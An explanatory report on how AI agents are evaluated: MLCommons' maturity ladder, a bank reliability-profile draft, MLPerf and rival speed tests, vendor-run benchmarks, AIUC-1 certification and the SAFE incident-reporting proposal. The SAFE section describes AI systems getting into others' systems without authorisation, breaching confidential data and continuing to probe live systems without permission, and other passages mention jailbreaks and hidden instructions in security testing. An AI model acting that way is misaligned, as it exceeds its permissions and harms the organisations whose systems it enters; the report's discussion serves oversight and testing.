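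In Vending-Bench, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices, arranges restocking, collects cash and pays daily fees, while demand changes with price and season. The score is the business's net worth, including cash and inventory. Some runs by the best models beat a human baseline, but results varied greatly. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery dates or fell into loops of increasingly confused behaviour after a fixable problem.

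McGregor and colleagues thought only the vending job might be ready for R1, and they wanted to study it more closely before deciding. The decision was difficult partly because they expressed each result as a percentage of a $10,000 profit, a target they describe as arbitrary and far below the true maximum. They also didn't report the vending result as pass^4, so it is harder to connect with consistency than the other three results.

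No agent definitively reached R1, because the scores on the first three jobs were too low and the score on the fourth was hard to interpret. These judgements are a year old, and McGregor and colleagues expected agents to cross the threshold soon.

Models have improved since then, but they are still inconsistent on other everyday work. ShellBench, a more recent benchmark, tests agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. Even the best model on it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. ShellBench covers different work from airline bookings, so this result doesn't show whether today's agents could pass an R1 test for them.

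The ladder has changed little. McGregor and colleagues revised the text after its first release but kept the V0.1 label. They now call the ladder a "progressive evaluation framework" instead of a collection of benchmarks. The new description is more accurate, because MLCommons had not yet built a benchmark for any level above R0. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists working benchmarks for chatbot safety and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. For agents, it lists only the workstream. In October 2026, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) still described the ladder as a prototype.

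### Problems with the design

The order of the levels makes sense if buyers wait for an agent to pass the early ones before they deploy it, but many don't. McGregor and colleagues based their car-sales example on a real incident in 2023, when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1. A similar chatbot that had never been shown to be capable of selling cars would not be eligible for the security test, even if it were already talking to the public. Likewise, no refund agent can reach R4 until MLCommons builds an R1 benchmark for refunds, however many shops use one.

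ShellBench's results also suggest that buyers need information from the later levels early on. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In a task involving laptop handover records, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts. A test that measured only task completion could count some of these attempts as successes.

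McGregor and colleagues give good reasons for MLCommons to spend its limited money in this order, but those reasons don't justify a deployer postponing security testing. Running a short set of known attacks on any agent already in use would be much cheaper than a full R4 benchmark and would catch the crudest failures.

A bigger problem is that the criteria have no pass marks. McGregor and colleagues consider a task ready for R1 when performance reaches a "reasonable threshold" for real use, but they give no numbers. In their imagined statements to airlines, the figures are 99.9% for ordinary bookings and 99% for passengers with disabilities or allergies, while BodegaBot moves on from R1 with 90%. It may be reasonable to leave the numbers open at this stage, since a mistake in ordering crisps matters less than a mistake in moving someone's savings. But without them, vendors don't know what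 threshold to aim for, and buyers can't tell what level of performance "capable" means.

Experience with another scheme suggests that pass marks can decide the outcome. Naik and colleagues rate released versions of agents on eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, by checking 40 capabilities such as keeping secrets safe and preventing endless runs. When they applied the scheme to 30 public agents, the results depended on the pass marks for each level, not on the weights given to different capabilities. The pass marks still need calibration, but other people can see and challenge them.

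McGregor and colleagues plan to address tasks in "market-centered" order, starting with systems that are close to real use. This follows from the scale problem, because a benchmark would not help buyers if nobody is about to sell the product. It also means commercial demand sets the priorities, so a rare but dangerous use could wait a long time. They deliberately chose first tasks in which the deployer can reverse a mistake or compensate the customer, such as shop purchases and returns. These are sensible tasks for learning how to build benchmarks, but this choice leaves the most serious uses without one.

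Some of the principles in R5, the last level, should come earlier. One is that an agent's actions shouldn't depend on irrelevant characteristics of the customer, and the example of failure is an agent that upgrades men at four times the rate of women. An airline could face discrimination claims over such an agent long before the agent became eligible for the R5 test. McGregor and colleagues say they may later split R5 into separate levels, and this principle would be a good one to move first.

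Another R5 principle concerns conflicts of interest. The ladder's first version covers what McGregor and colleagues call deployer agents, which serve the organisation that runs them when its interests differ from the customer's. In their example, a customer is willing to buy a premium ticket but would accept basic economy, and the agent must book the premium ticket to pass. For now, a high R5 grade would therefore partly reflect how well an agent sells. McGregor and colleagues add that a deployer's long-term interests would usually rule out objectionable treatment of customers, and they plan a later set of principles for agents that work on the customer's behalf.

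### Criteria for a bank's own agents

MLCommons has since begun to write criteria for a single industry. It says its Financial Services Working Group includes several banks, so likely deployers are more directly involved in this work than they were in the ladder. The group's main proposal so far is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft circulated for comment in September. Its first author, Michael Hsu, is a former acting head of a US banking regulator.

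Hsu and colleagues assess a deployment, which is a particular version of a model in a particular harness, with the tools and permissions that one bank has given it. The ladder assesses a product, so they treat a vendor's result on it as useful evidence but "never a substitute" for testing the deployment, because the bank's settings determine what the agent can access.

For each deployment D, the bank would state the limits within which it claims the agent is reliable:

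S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's autonomy, from T0, where it can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time. O is the setting, including the customers, the data and the country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, chosen from 12 classes that run from reading data to creating other agents. C is the controls on the agent, such as spending caps and approval steps. In one of the draft's examples, an agent that sorts out problem payments may read records, analyse them, draft messages and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers.

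The claim can have one of three levels of support. At Level 1, the bank compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. Each of the four parts (autonomy, setting, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor had verified the setting, actions and controls but the bank had only asserted the degree of autonomy, the whole claim would be at Level 1.

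The draft handles human control better than the ladder does. In the ladder's car-sales example, all the agents count as controlled because a dealership manager must approve every deal. But a manager who clicks "approve" without reading controls very little, and R3b is supposed to protect the user, who here is the car buyer. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. They also suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the agent moves from tier T2, where a person approves each important action, to T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure.

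The draft addresses dangerous failures with "floors", conditions that an agent must meet however well it does on average. For example, an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime would fail if it invented a fact in a report. The test plan includes hostile inputs and hidden instructions alongside routine work, so testers can use them before the agent has passed an earlier level. The result would still not certify a bank's cybersecurity in general. A significant change, such as a new model version or a new tool, can void the reliability claim until the bank tests the agent again.

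Some gaps in the ladder remain. One minimum requirement in the draft's examples is that an agent recognise the limits of its permitted work at a rate above "the mandatory threshold", but Hsu and colleagues don't specify that threshold. They also list how many times a tester should repeat each test as an open research question.

Comparing agents across banks is even harder, because one bank can't reproduce a test run inside another's systems. A shared test environment would allow comparisons but would be less realistic than a bank's own systems. Hsu and colleagues would therefore record a shared benchmark result separately and not let it raise the level of the bank's claim. MLCommons hasn't built the shared environment yet. It is the last of five planned phases and probably the most expensive, although it would most help banks that can't afford to test agents themselves.

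## How MLPerf turns agent work into a speed test

In July 2026, MLCommons added an agent test to MLPerf, its long-running family of speed benchmarks. The test measures how fast a computing system serves agents. Speed matters to the retailer because its refund agent has to serve hundreds of customers at once. The choice of chips and software affects how long those customers wait and how much each refund costs to process.

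A fast system can still run an untrustworthy agent. In *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has its own speed test, distinguishes two kinds of benchmark that people often confuse. An agent task evaluation, such as τ-bench, measures whether an agent completes its task correctly, and typically reports a success rate. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and an agentic inference benchmark, such as MLPerf's agent test, tests whether a computing system can handle the agent's traffic. It reports speed, capacity and cost.

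### Where the test fits in MLPerf

The agent test is connected to two parts of MLPerf. The older part, MLPerf Inference, measures how fast systems run trained models, and its working group publishes results about every six months, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*. The working group picks the model and data, limits how far a company may change the model, and measures how fast the hardware runs it. Gimlet Labs (2026), which sells a service that spreads AI work across different makers' chips, explained this process when it joined MLCommons to help write agent tests.

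The newer part is MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons first demonstrated in March 2026. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* presents it as an extension of MLPerf Inference for generative AI. In the older tests, the program that sent the requests and the program that ran the model ran as a single process on the same system. Endpoints separates them. The testing program sends requests to a web address, as a shop's software would, so it can test a rented cloud service as well as a company's own machines. Companies can also submit results at any time instead of waiting for the next round.

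*Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent test as a new track of MLPerf Inference. A task force of the Inference working group built it, but it runs on the Endpoints software, and its results now appear under the Endpoints name. Endpoints is broader than the agent test. Its demonstration in March, before the agent test existed, covered models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave published a result under version 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1, another model from that demonstration. Version 1.0, with agent results, followed in November.

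### Replaying recorded work

The test consists of recorded trajectories from coding and from enterprise workflows. Xu reports more than 900 trajectories and more than 30,000 turns, an average of about 33 turns per trajectory. A turn is one request to the model and its reply.

The two kinds differ a lot, which the average doesn't show. The coding trajectories tend to be long. They come from software repairs in the style of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. In the enterprise workflows, an agent might gather a customer's details, call tools, interpret the results and ask a follow-up question. Xu says these workflows often finish in relatively few turns, but each begins with a very long prompt containing dozens of tool definitions, business rules, policies and account details.

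At launch, the test used two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with up to 262,000 tokens of context. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the context is everything the model takes into account when it replies. For version 1.0, NVIDIA (2026) reported results on Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the same Qwen model. Anyone can download models like these and run them on their own chips, so they suit a comparison of hardware. A retailer whose agent uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't tell from the results how fast its agent runs.

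A contributor with the username hvagadia (2026) documented the replay program in June, shortly before the launch, so some details may have changed since. This is evidently Harshil Vagadia of NVIDIA, one of the task force's two chairs. A refund conversation would go through the program like this:

1. The program sends the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the customer's first message to the system under test.
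2. The model replies, perhaps with a request to look up the order.
3. The program waits for the reply to finish. It never has more than one request open for the same conversation.
4. It sends the next turn, which contains the result of the lookup. No database is involved, because the result comes from the recording. The program can first pause for as long as the recording specifies, to imitate the time a tool takes.
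5. When the conversation ends, the program starts another one.

The program runs many conversations at once, up to a set limit. If the limit is 32, it starts 32 conversations and begins the 33rd when one finishes. If a reply takes too long, the program abandons the rest of that conversation.

Delays add up because each turn starts only after the previous reply arrives. Two extra seconds per turn add more than a minute to a trajectory of 33 turns. In a test with separate questions, a slow answer delays only the user waiting for it.

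The model seems to continue from the recorded conversation, not its own earlier replies. Older instructions for the replay program describe a check that the history sent at every turn matches the original recording. If so, a model that looks up the wrong order on turn two still receives the right order's details on turn three. This gives every system nearly the same amount of work, which a fair speed comparison needs, but the replay can't show how an agent's mistakes compound.

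### Why saved work matters so much

An agent's context grows because each turn includes everything that came before it. NVIDIA plotted this for 230 of the trajectories in version 1.0, all with more than ten model replies. The median context was about 30,000 tokens at the first reply and about 200,000 by the 300th, though few trajectories lasted that long.

Before a model can reply, the system has to process the whole context, which produces intermediate results for every token. The system can keep these results, called the KV cache, in memory and reuse them if a later request begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching. The match has to start at the first token, so if a shop's software puts the current time at the top of the agent's instructions, the cache becomes useless every time the clock changes.

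Suppose the refund agent's instructions take up 20,000 tokens and each of ten turns adds another 1,000. Without a cache, the system processes 21,000 tokens on the first turn, 22,000 on the second and so on up to 30,000 on the tenth, for a total of 255,000. With a cache, it processes the instructions once and then only the new text on each turn, for a total of 30,000. If the instructions are already cached from an earlier customer's conversation, the total falls to 10,000.

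Real agents offer similar savings. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* notes that most of an agent's context can come from the cache, since each reply is added to the end of the context for the next request.

The two kinds of work in MLPerf test different parts of this mechanism. Long coding sessions fill the memory that holds the cache, so the system has to choose what to keep. Enterprise workflows test whether the system can reuse the same long opening across thousands of conversations. This is harder when the work is spread over many machines, because a request may reach one that doesn't hold the right cache. The replay program therefore labels each request with its conversation, so that the system can send it to the same machine as before. A retailer's own software would need to send a similar label, or the retailer may not get the speed measured in the test.

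The program can also add a distinct string, called a salt, to the end of each conversation's instructions. A system can reuse cached work from another conversation only up to the point where the two texts first differ, so the salt limits that reuse. Without the salt, a system might look unrealistically fast because it had already processed most of the test.

Software for managing the cache can greatly increase the output of the same chips. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* replayed a long coding workload on 24 chips with an earlier Kimi model. The baseline assigned requests to machines in rotation. Adding four improvements, including routing requests to the machine with the right cache and moving cached results to other memory, roughly tripled each chip's output. An MLPerf result therefore reflects both the chips and the software, and a buyer who installs the same chips with ordinary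 software should expect less output.

### Throughput against interactivity

MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, the site that displays the results, plots throughput against interactivity. Throughput is the number of tokens the whole system produces per second, and interactivity is the number each user receives per second.

Improving either total output or the speed of each reply usually worsens the other. To produce each new token, a chip has to read much of the model from its memory, and a single read can advance many conversations by one token each. Serving more conversations together therefore raises total output, but every step takes longer, so each customer's reply arrives more slowly.

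Here is an invented system at three operating points, each of which is a measured run with a given number of conversations:

| Operating point | Conversations at once | Interactivity (tokens per second per user) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| C | 200 | 25 | 5,000 |

If a refund takes 6,000 tokens of output, the customer waits 60 seconds at A, 100 seconds at B and 240 seconds at C, not counting the time for tools and for processing the context. But C produces five times as much output as A on the same equipment, so each refund costs about a fifth as much. A shop with customers waiting in a chat window might choose A or B, while one that processes refund requests overnight would choose C.

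None of these points is better than another on both measures, so all three belong on the system's Pareto curve. Suppose the engineers try another setting and get 2,500 tokens per second in total and 50 per user. B is better on both measures, so nobody would have a reason to use the new setting, and it stays off the curve.

MLCommons draws the curve as a series of steps rather than a smooth line. If the shop needs at least 50 tokens per second per user, the steps show 3,000 in total, which the system achieved at B. A straight line from B to C would give about 3,570, but nobody has measured that result, and performance can drop suddenly when memory runs out.

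Steps avoid overstating a system's performance, but they can understate it if the owner tested only a few points. NVIDIA's comparison of two of its systems on Kimi K3, with a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, may be an example. The newer Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second with 1,024 requests in progress and gave each user 50.4. The older GB300 produced 2,210 with 48 requests and gave each user 56.2. Per unit of power allotted, Vera Rubin produced about 11 times as much, though MLCommons had verified only the GB300 result at the time. GB300 ran 6.2 tokens per second above the per-user minimum, so a run closer to 50 might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much.

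A chart with two measures leaves out the wait for the first token. In the same results, one turn in ten on Vera Rubin waited more than about 4.7 seconds for its first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on GB300. An agent has to wait at every turn, so a buyer should check the waiting times in the detailed report for each run.

MLCommons also lets companies adjust their settings for each operating point, so the curve shows what a system can do in several configurations. An operator that wants B by day and C by night may have to reconfigure the system twice a day.

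### Stopping a system from trading quality for speed

A company could easily raise its speed by making the agent worse. It could store the model's numbers less precisely, cut the reasoning short or end replies early. Xu says the test enforces accuracy at three levels, so that a system can't win by "quietly truncating answers". NVIDIA describes three checks, which are presumably the same ones:

- **Tool calls.** During the speed run, the test compares the tool calls that the model generates with reference values. In a refund conversation, this might reveal that the model had tried to cancel an order when it should have looked it up.
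- **Workflow intent.** The test also compares the model's "intent" with a reference. The replay program's records mention intent codes, so this is probably a label for what the case requires, such as a refund or a change of address.
- **SWE-bench Verified.** In a separate run, the model has to solve real programming problems from start to finish. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts only if the repaired software passes its tests.

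The first two checks add little work because they use replies the system has to generate anyway. The third is slower, but it makes up for the main weakness of the replay because the agent's mistakes carry over into later turns. A small loss of quality that hardly shows on single turns can therefore show up in the final score.

These checks protect well against cheating on speed. But while they test whether the model still performs as well as it should when served quickly, they don't show that it was good enough for the job to begin with. If the reference model often misreads a shop's refund policy, a system that reproduces its behaviour perfectly will misread the policy just as often. The checks also don't cover most of what the maturity ladder requires, such as asking for consent or keeping customers' data confidential.

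Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, tells NVIDIA's customers that the test "checks that the agents still complete their tasks correctly". This is fair for coding, where SWE-bench Verified tests exactly that, but it overstates what is checked for enterprise workflows. NVIDIA's more technical description mentions no test of whether an agent completes a business process, only comparisons with reference values along the way.

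### Time spent on tools

The replay program can pause to imitate the time that tools take, but the pauses are the same for every system. A system that runs tools quickly therefore scores no better for it, although its customers would notice the speed.

For some agents, this leaves out much of the waiting time. Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin studied records from Azure's cloud and ran experiments with several agent frameworks. In one experiment, a single job made 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* quotes analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that tools took at least as long as the model in more than 27% of requests. Tools usually run on ordinary processors while the model runs on specialised chips, so either can delay the other.

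MLCommons does measure tool time in a different benchmark, for personal computers. Its *MLPerf Client v2.0 Expands AI PC Benchmarking with Image Generation* (2026) announced tests with a software engineering agent and a data analysis agent, which report the time for the whole job and how much of it went to the model and to the tools. Tool time is easier to measure on a PC, where everything runs on one machine. A company's agent might use a payment service that someone else runs, and that service's delays wouldn't help a buyer compare chips. Fixed pauses are reasonable for comparing chips, but the retailer would have to add its own tool times to estimate how long a refund takes.

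### Who built which part

Xu, a researcher at Workato who worked on the test, sets out what each company contributed:

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Harshil Vagadia co-chaired the task force. NVIDIA also generated the coding trajectories and supplied a component that speeds up Kimi K2.6. |
| Intel | Tianmu Li co-chaired the task force. |
| AMD | Poovaiah Palangappa and Rita Brugarolas Brufau made leading contributions. |
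| Workato | Zhaozhuo Xu, Qi Yang Huang and colleagues built the enterprise workflows. |

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all sell chips that companies can enter in the test. The Decoder reported that NVIDIA has said it is driving the definition of MLPerf Endpoints as a whole.

NVIDIA's component for Kimi K2.6 does speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and continues from there. Checking several tokens together takes much less time than producing them one by one, and if the check is strict, output quality doesn't suffer. The gain depends on how often the guesses are correct, so a predictor has to suit its model. Sharing a predictor gives every company that runs the model a similar starting point.

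Workato, the only one of the four that doesn't make chips, sells software that connects a company's business systems and runs processes across them. Xu argues that the obstacle to a test like this was a lack of realistic workflows, not of measurement methods. These workflows are the tools, business rules and prompts that determine how an agent's context grows, and in Xu's view only a company that runs such agents can supply them. The customers' requests and data can be artificial, so Workato built the trajectories from its knowledge of real workflows and simulated the traffic.

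The argument flatters Workato, but it is partly right. Someone who invents a business agent from scratch could easily give it six tools and a page of rules, whereas a real one has dozens of tools and a long policy manual. The test would then make much less use of the cache and might favour the wrong system. "Only" is too strong, though, because any large company that runs its own agents could supply workflows, including the retailer. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes another approach, in which the company's rival test uses real coding sessions from volunteers with the text removed.

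### What outsiders can check

Workato says the trajectories and the reference software are available under an open licence. Outsiders can therefore count the tools in each enterprise workflow, measure the length of the instructions and see how quickly the context grows. They can check the reference tool calls for mistakes, as other researchers did with τ-bench's answer keys. They can also run the full test on their own system and see whether the speed is similar to the published one.

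The files aren't enough to establish whether the workflows are typical. Someone would have to compare them with records from companies that use agents, and Workato's customers have good reasons to keep theirs private. Real customers also change their minds, send photographs of broken goods and all complain at once, and an outsider can't tell how much of this Workato's simulated traffic leaves out. Even if the simulation matches the traffic of Workato's customers, it may not match that of companies that built their agents with other software.

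Publishing the trajectories also lets vendors tune their systems to them. According to NVIDIA, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis keeps the trajectories in its own speed test private for this reason. The danger is smaller than with a test of ability, because memorising answers doesn't help a vendor much when the score depends on speed. But a vendor could still adjust its cache to the exact lengths and repetitions in the files, and some of that gain would disappear with other agents.

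The retailer can avoid most of these problems by recording a few hundred of its own refund conversations, removing the customers' details and converting the recordings to the same format. The replay program accepts any file in that format, so the retailer could run it on each system on its shortlist and measure how fast each one handles refunds.

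## Tests made by buyers, security groups and private evaluators

The retailer can use tests and rules for agents from private evaluators, security companies and an insurance start-up, rather than run every test itself or wait for MLCommons to write one. These organizations often published them within months of starting work. One company or a small group usually makes the decisions that MLCommons divides among its members, so a buyer needs to know who paid for a test, who wrote the tasks, who ran them and what they kept secret.

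### Tests that a vendor writes and another firm runs

ITBench-AA tests whether an agent can work out why a company's computer systems have failed. In *ITBench-AA* (2026), their launch announcement from May, Artificial Analysis and IBM say that IBM supplied the incidents and the correct answers, while Artificial Analysis built the test and runs it. They published 40 of the 59 tasks and kept the other 19 private. They don't say in the announcement who paid.

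In each task, the agent searches a snapshot of alerts, logs and other records, then lists the components it identifies as causes of the failure. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of its listed components that are true causes. In one public task, a website's front end stops working because a network rule is blocking its traffic. An agent that lists only the network rule scores 100%, and one that also lists a component that didn't cause the failure scores 50%.

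The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Naming wrong suspects lowers the score, so the model may still have found the cause in more than half of the incidents. An agent that always found a single cause but also named one wrong suspect each time would score only 50%. An engineer could easily check two suspects, but the wrong one would be a serious problem for a company that let the agent shut down whatever it blamed.

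Scores have since risen, and GPT-5.6 Sol now leads Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The top two differ by about a third of one task, which is too little to show which is better. Jha and colleagues reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4% of incidents of this kind on IBM's original benchmark. That benchmark had different tasks and scoring, so comparing its result with the newer scores doesn't measure progress.

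Having Artificial Analysis run the test prevents some kinds of favouritism. Artificial Analysis puts every model in the same harness and repeats each task three times, so IBM can't pick the settings or the luckiest run. But IBM chose the incidents, knows the answers to the private tasks, and makes language models of its own.

Artificial Analysis has similar arrangements for many other tests. It runs a coding test from Cognition, a business-workflow test from ServiceNow and a legal test from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. These companies know the work well, but each has an interest in how people measure it.

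Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to large companies, created the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index. The index tests models on business tasks that require several steps, tool use and decisions under uncertainty. Kamiwaza designed it to keep models from benefiting if they saw test questions in training. After running 170,000 test items on 35 model configurations, Kamiwaza concluded that rankings on traditional benchmarks poorly predict performance on this kind of work.

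Newer models don't always do better on the index. According to Signal65's *Benchmarking Leadership in Open and Proprietary Models* (2026), GPT-5 came first with 95.7%, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 89.1%. A retailer should therefore retest its refund agent before accepting a model upgrade.

Small differences in index scores mean little. The top ten includes two versions of the same Qwen model, one in a less precise numerical format, and their scores differ by 1.6 points. Signal65 also found that some models were more accurate on Amazon's cloud service than on local hardware. It reports that open models took seven of the top ten places, counting both Qwen versions.

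Sentient Arena involves outside organisations earlier, since its partners help define what "production-ready reasoning" means. This could bring in buyers' knowledge, but a partner that also sells agents would be helping to set the standard for its own products.

### Two speed tests for coding agents

Artificial Analysis also runs a speed test, AA-AgentPerf, which launched in June 2026, a month before MLPerf's agent workload. It originally reported how many agents a system could serve at once per megawatt of power. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed down the highest number it could handle. The easiest target required three-quarters of requests to receive at least 20 tokens per second and 95% to receive their first token within ten seconds.

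Callahan (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, an article on the news site Forkast, that Artificial Analysis developed the test "in collaboration with NVIDIA", but gave no source. Artificial Analysis says that a year of work with unnamed chip companies, cloud providers, developers and buyers shaped the test. NVIDIA credits Artificial Analysis with creating it and thanks its own engineers for "this work", which could refer to tuning NVIDIA's systems for the test. NVIDIA was probably one of the chip companies consulted, but these statements aren't good evidence that it helped write the test.

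For the first results, NVIDIA submitted tuned configurations for its newer B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis configured NVIDIA's older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself. Artificial Analysis warned that those two systems might have more room for improvement. Callahan reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 3,551 for the MI355X at the easiest target. Tuning may account for some of that 26-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

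SemiAnalysis launched a rival test, AgentX, in August. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes the recordings used in its test, which show three open models fixing problems in public code. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes recordings from people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and agreed to share their sessions.

| | AA-AgentPerf | AgentX |
|---|---|---|
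| Source | Open models working on public code | 393 Claude Code sessions |
| Text in the replay | Original | Artificial |
| Input per request | Mean of about 27,000 tokens | Median of 142,000 tokens |
| Who can see the recordings | Participants get 500; the full test set is private | Anyone |
| Who paid | Not stated | SemiAnalysis, which spent over $3 million on the dataset |

To avoid revealing anyone's software, SemiAnalysis divides each volunteer's session into blocks of 64 tokens and replaces every block with a code. Each code depends on the block's text and everything before it, so two requests that begin with the same text also begin with the same codes. The replay program then fills the blocks with artificial text. This preserves the lengths, the timing and the work that a cache can reuse.

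The artificial text makes speculative decoding harder to test. A small predictor can't guess the next tokens of meaningless filler as well as it guesses real code, so SemiAnalysis fixes the number of accepted guesses at a level measured in a separate benchmark. AA-AgentPerf avoids this problem by keeping the original text.

AgentX has the advantage of recording how people actually use a coding agent. Its median request is longer than AA-AgentPerf's longest (about 131,000 tokens), so AgentX requires far more cache memory. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other. But AgentX leaves out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so it doesn't represent short jobs.

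Secrecy makes AA-AgentPerf harder to exploit than AgentX but also harder to check. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) count more than 70 changes that developers made to widely used software with AgentX as a target, and say most will carry over to real traffic. That is plausible for general improvements to caching, but a score on the public recordings can't prove it.

Chip makers contributed to AgentX too. Quilici and colleagues thank people at NVIDIA and AMD, including AMD's Poovaiah Palangappa, who also worked on MLPerf's agent test. When the same people work on competing benchmarks, the tests may share more assumptions than one would expect from tests with different owners.

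A buyer also can't compare throughput figures across the tests without checking which tokens each one counts. Artificial Analysis includes input tokens, even cached ones, so a request with 27,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens adds 27,300 to the total. Both tests cover only coding, so neither measures how quickly a system would handle the retailer's refunds.

### Approval, certificates and insurance

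The Enterprise Autonomy Benchmark has three cases, and an agent attempts each one three times. Any submission before approval counts as a failure, however fast the agent is. The maturity ladder has a similar requirement for a "controlled" agent, but τ-bench's scoring can miss a submission made without approval.

The strict rule suits a buyer who can't accept even one unauthorised payment, but nine runs are too few to show that such payments are rare. An agent that acted too early in one run out of 20 would still have a 63% chance of passing all nine.

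AIUC-1 covers much more, with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched this certification standard in 2025. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, examines the standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

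Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that has contributed to AIUC-1, lists the certification in its public registry. More than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium behind the standard, so buyers' security staff seem to have a larger role here than in the maturity ladder.

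LRQA, another firm that offers AIUC-1 services, says early adopters include Intercom. Intercom developed the Fin customer-service agent, so the retailer could well come across this certificate when choosing a refund agent.

AIUC's business model gives it conflicting incentives. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Vendors choose their own auditors, who may want repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

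AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. Rune Kvist, one of the founders, told Fortune (2025) that vendors whose agents pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. The founders' argument about strictness is sound for agents that AIUC insures, as long as AIUC bears a large part of the losses itself, but it doesn't apply when a vendor gets the certificate without buying a policy.

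The certificate's scope is a more immediate concern for a buyer. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data the audit covers. A vendor could get certification for an agent that answers questions about refunds and then sell the retailer a version that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which versions the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

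### A system for reporting incidents

Tests and audits work best when their designers know how agents have failed elsewhere, but companies rarely share this information. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has proposed a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA introduced the alliance in July 2026. The founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, describes a movement to share open tools for protecting software and agents. It also defends models that anyone can download, which often run on NVIDIA's chips.

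The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed its SAFE guidelines one week after it formed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Believing the system was only a simulation would not excuse a company from reporting.

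A member would follow these steps:

- It warns affected organisations as soon as possible and preserves the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and permissions.
- Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential report.
- Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate.
- Within 90 days, it reports on what it has done to fix the problem.

If the retailer's agent used a supplier's account without permission, the retailer would have to report it. The retailer would probably not have to report a duplicate refund, so buyers would learn more from SAFE about security than about everyday mistakes.

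The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. An NVIDIA executive told Axios there had been very little pushback, but companies may become more cautious when they have an actual incident to report.

Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation's stewardship in September, which should help. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face, so one of the five lead drafters may soon own another.

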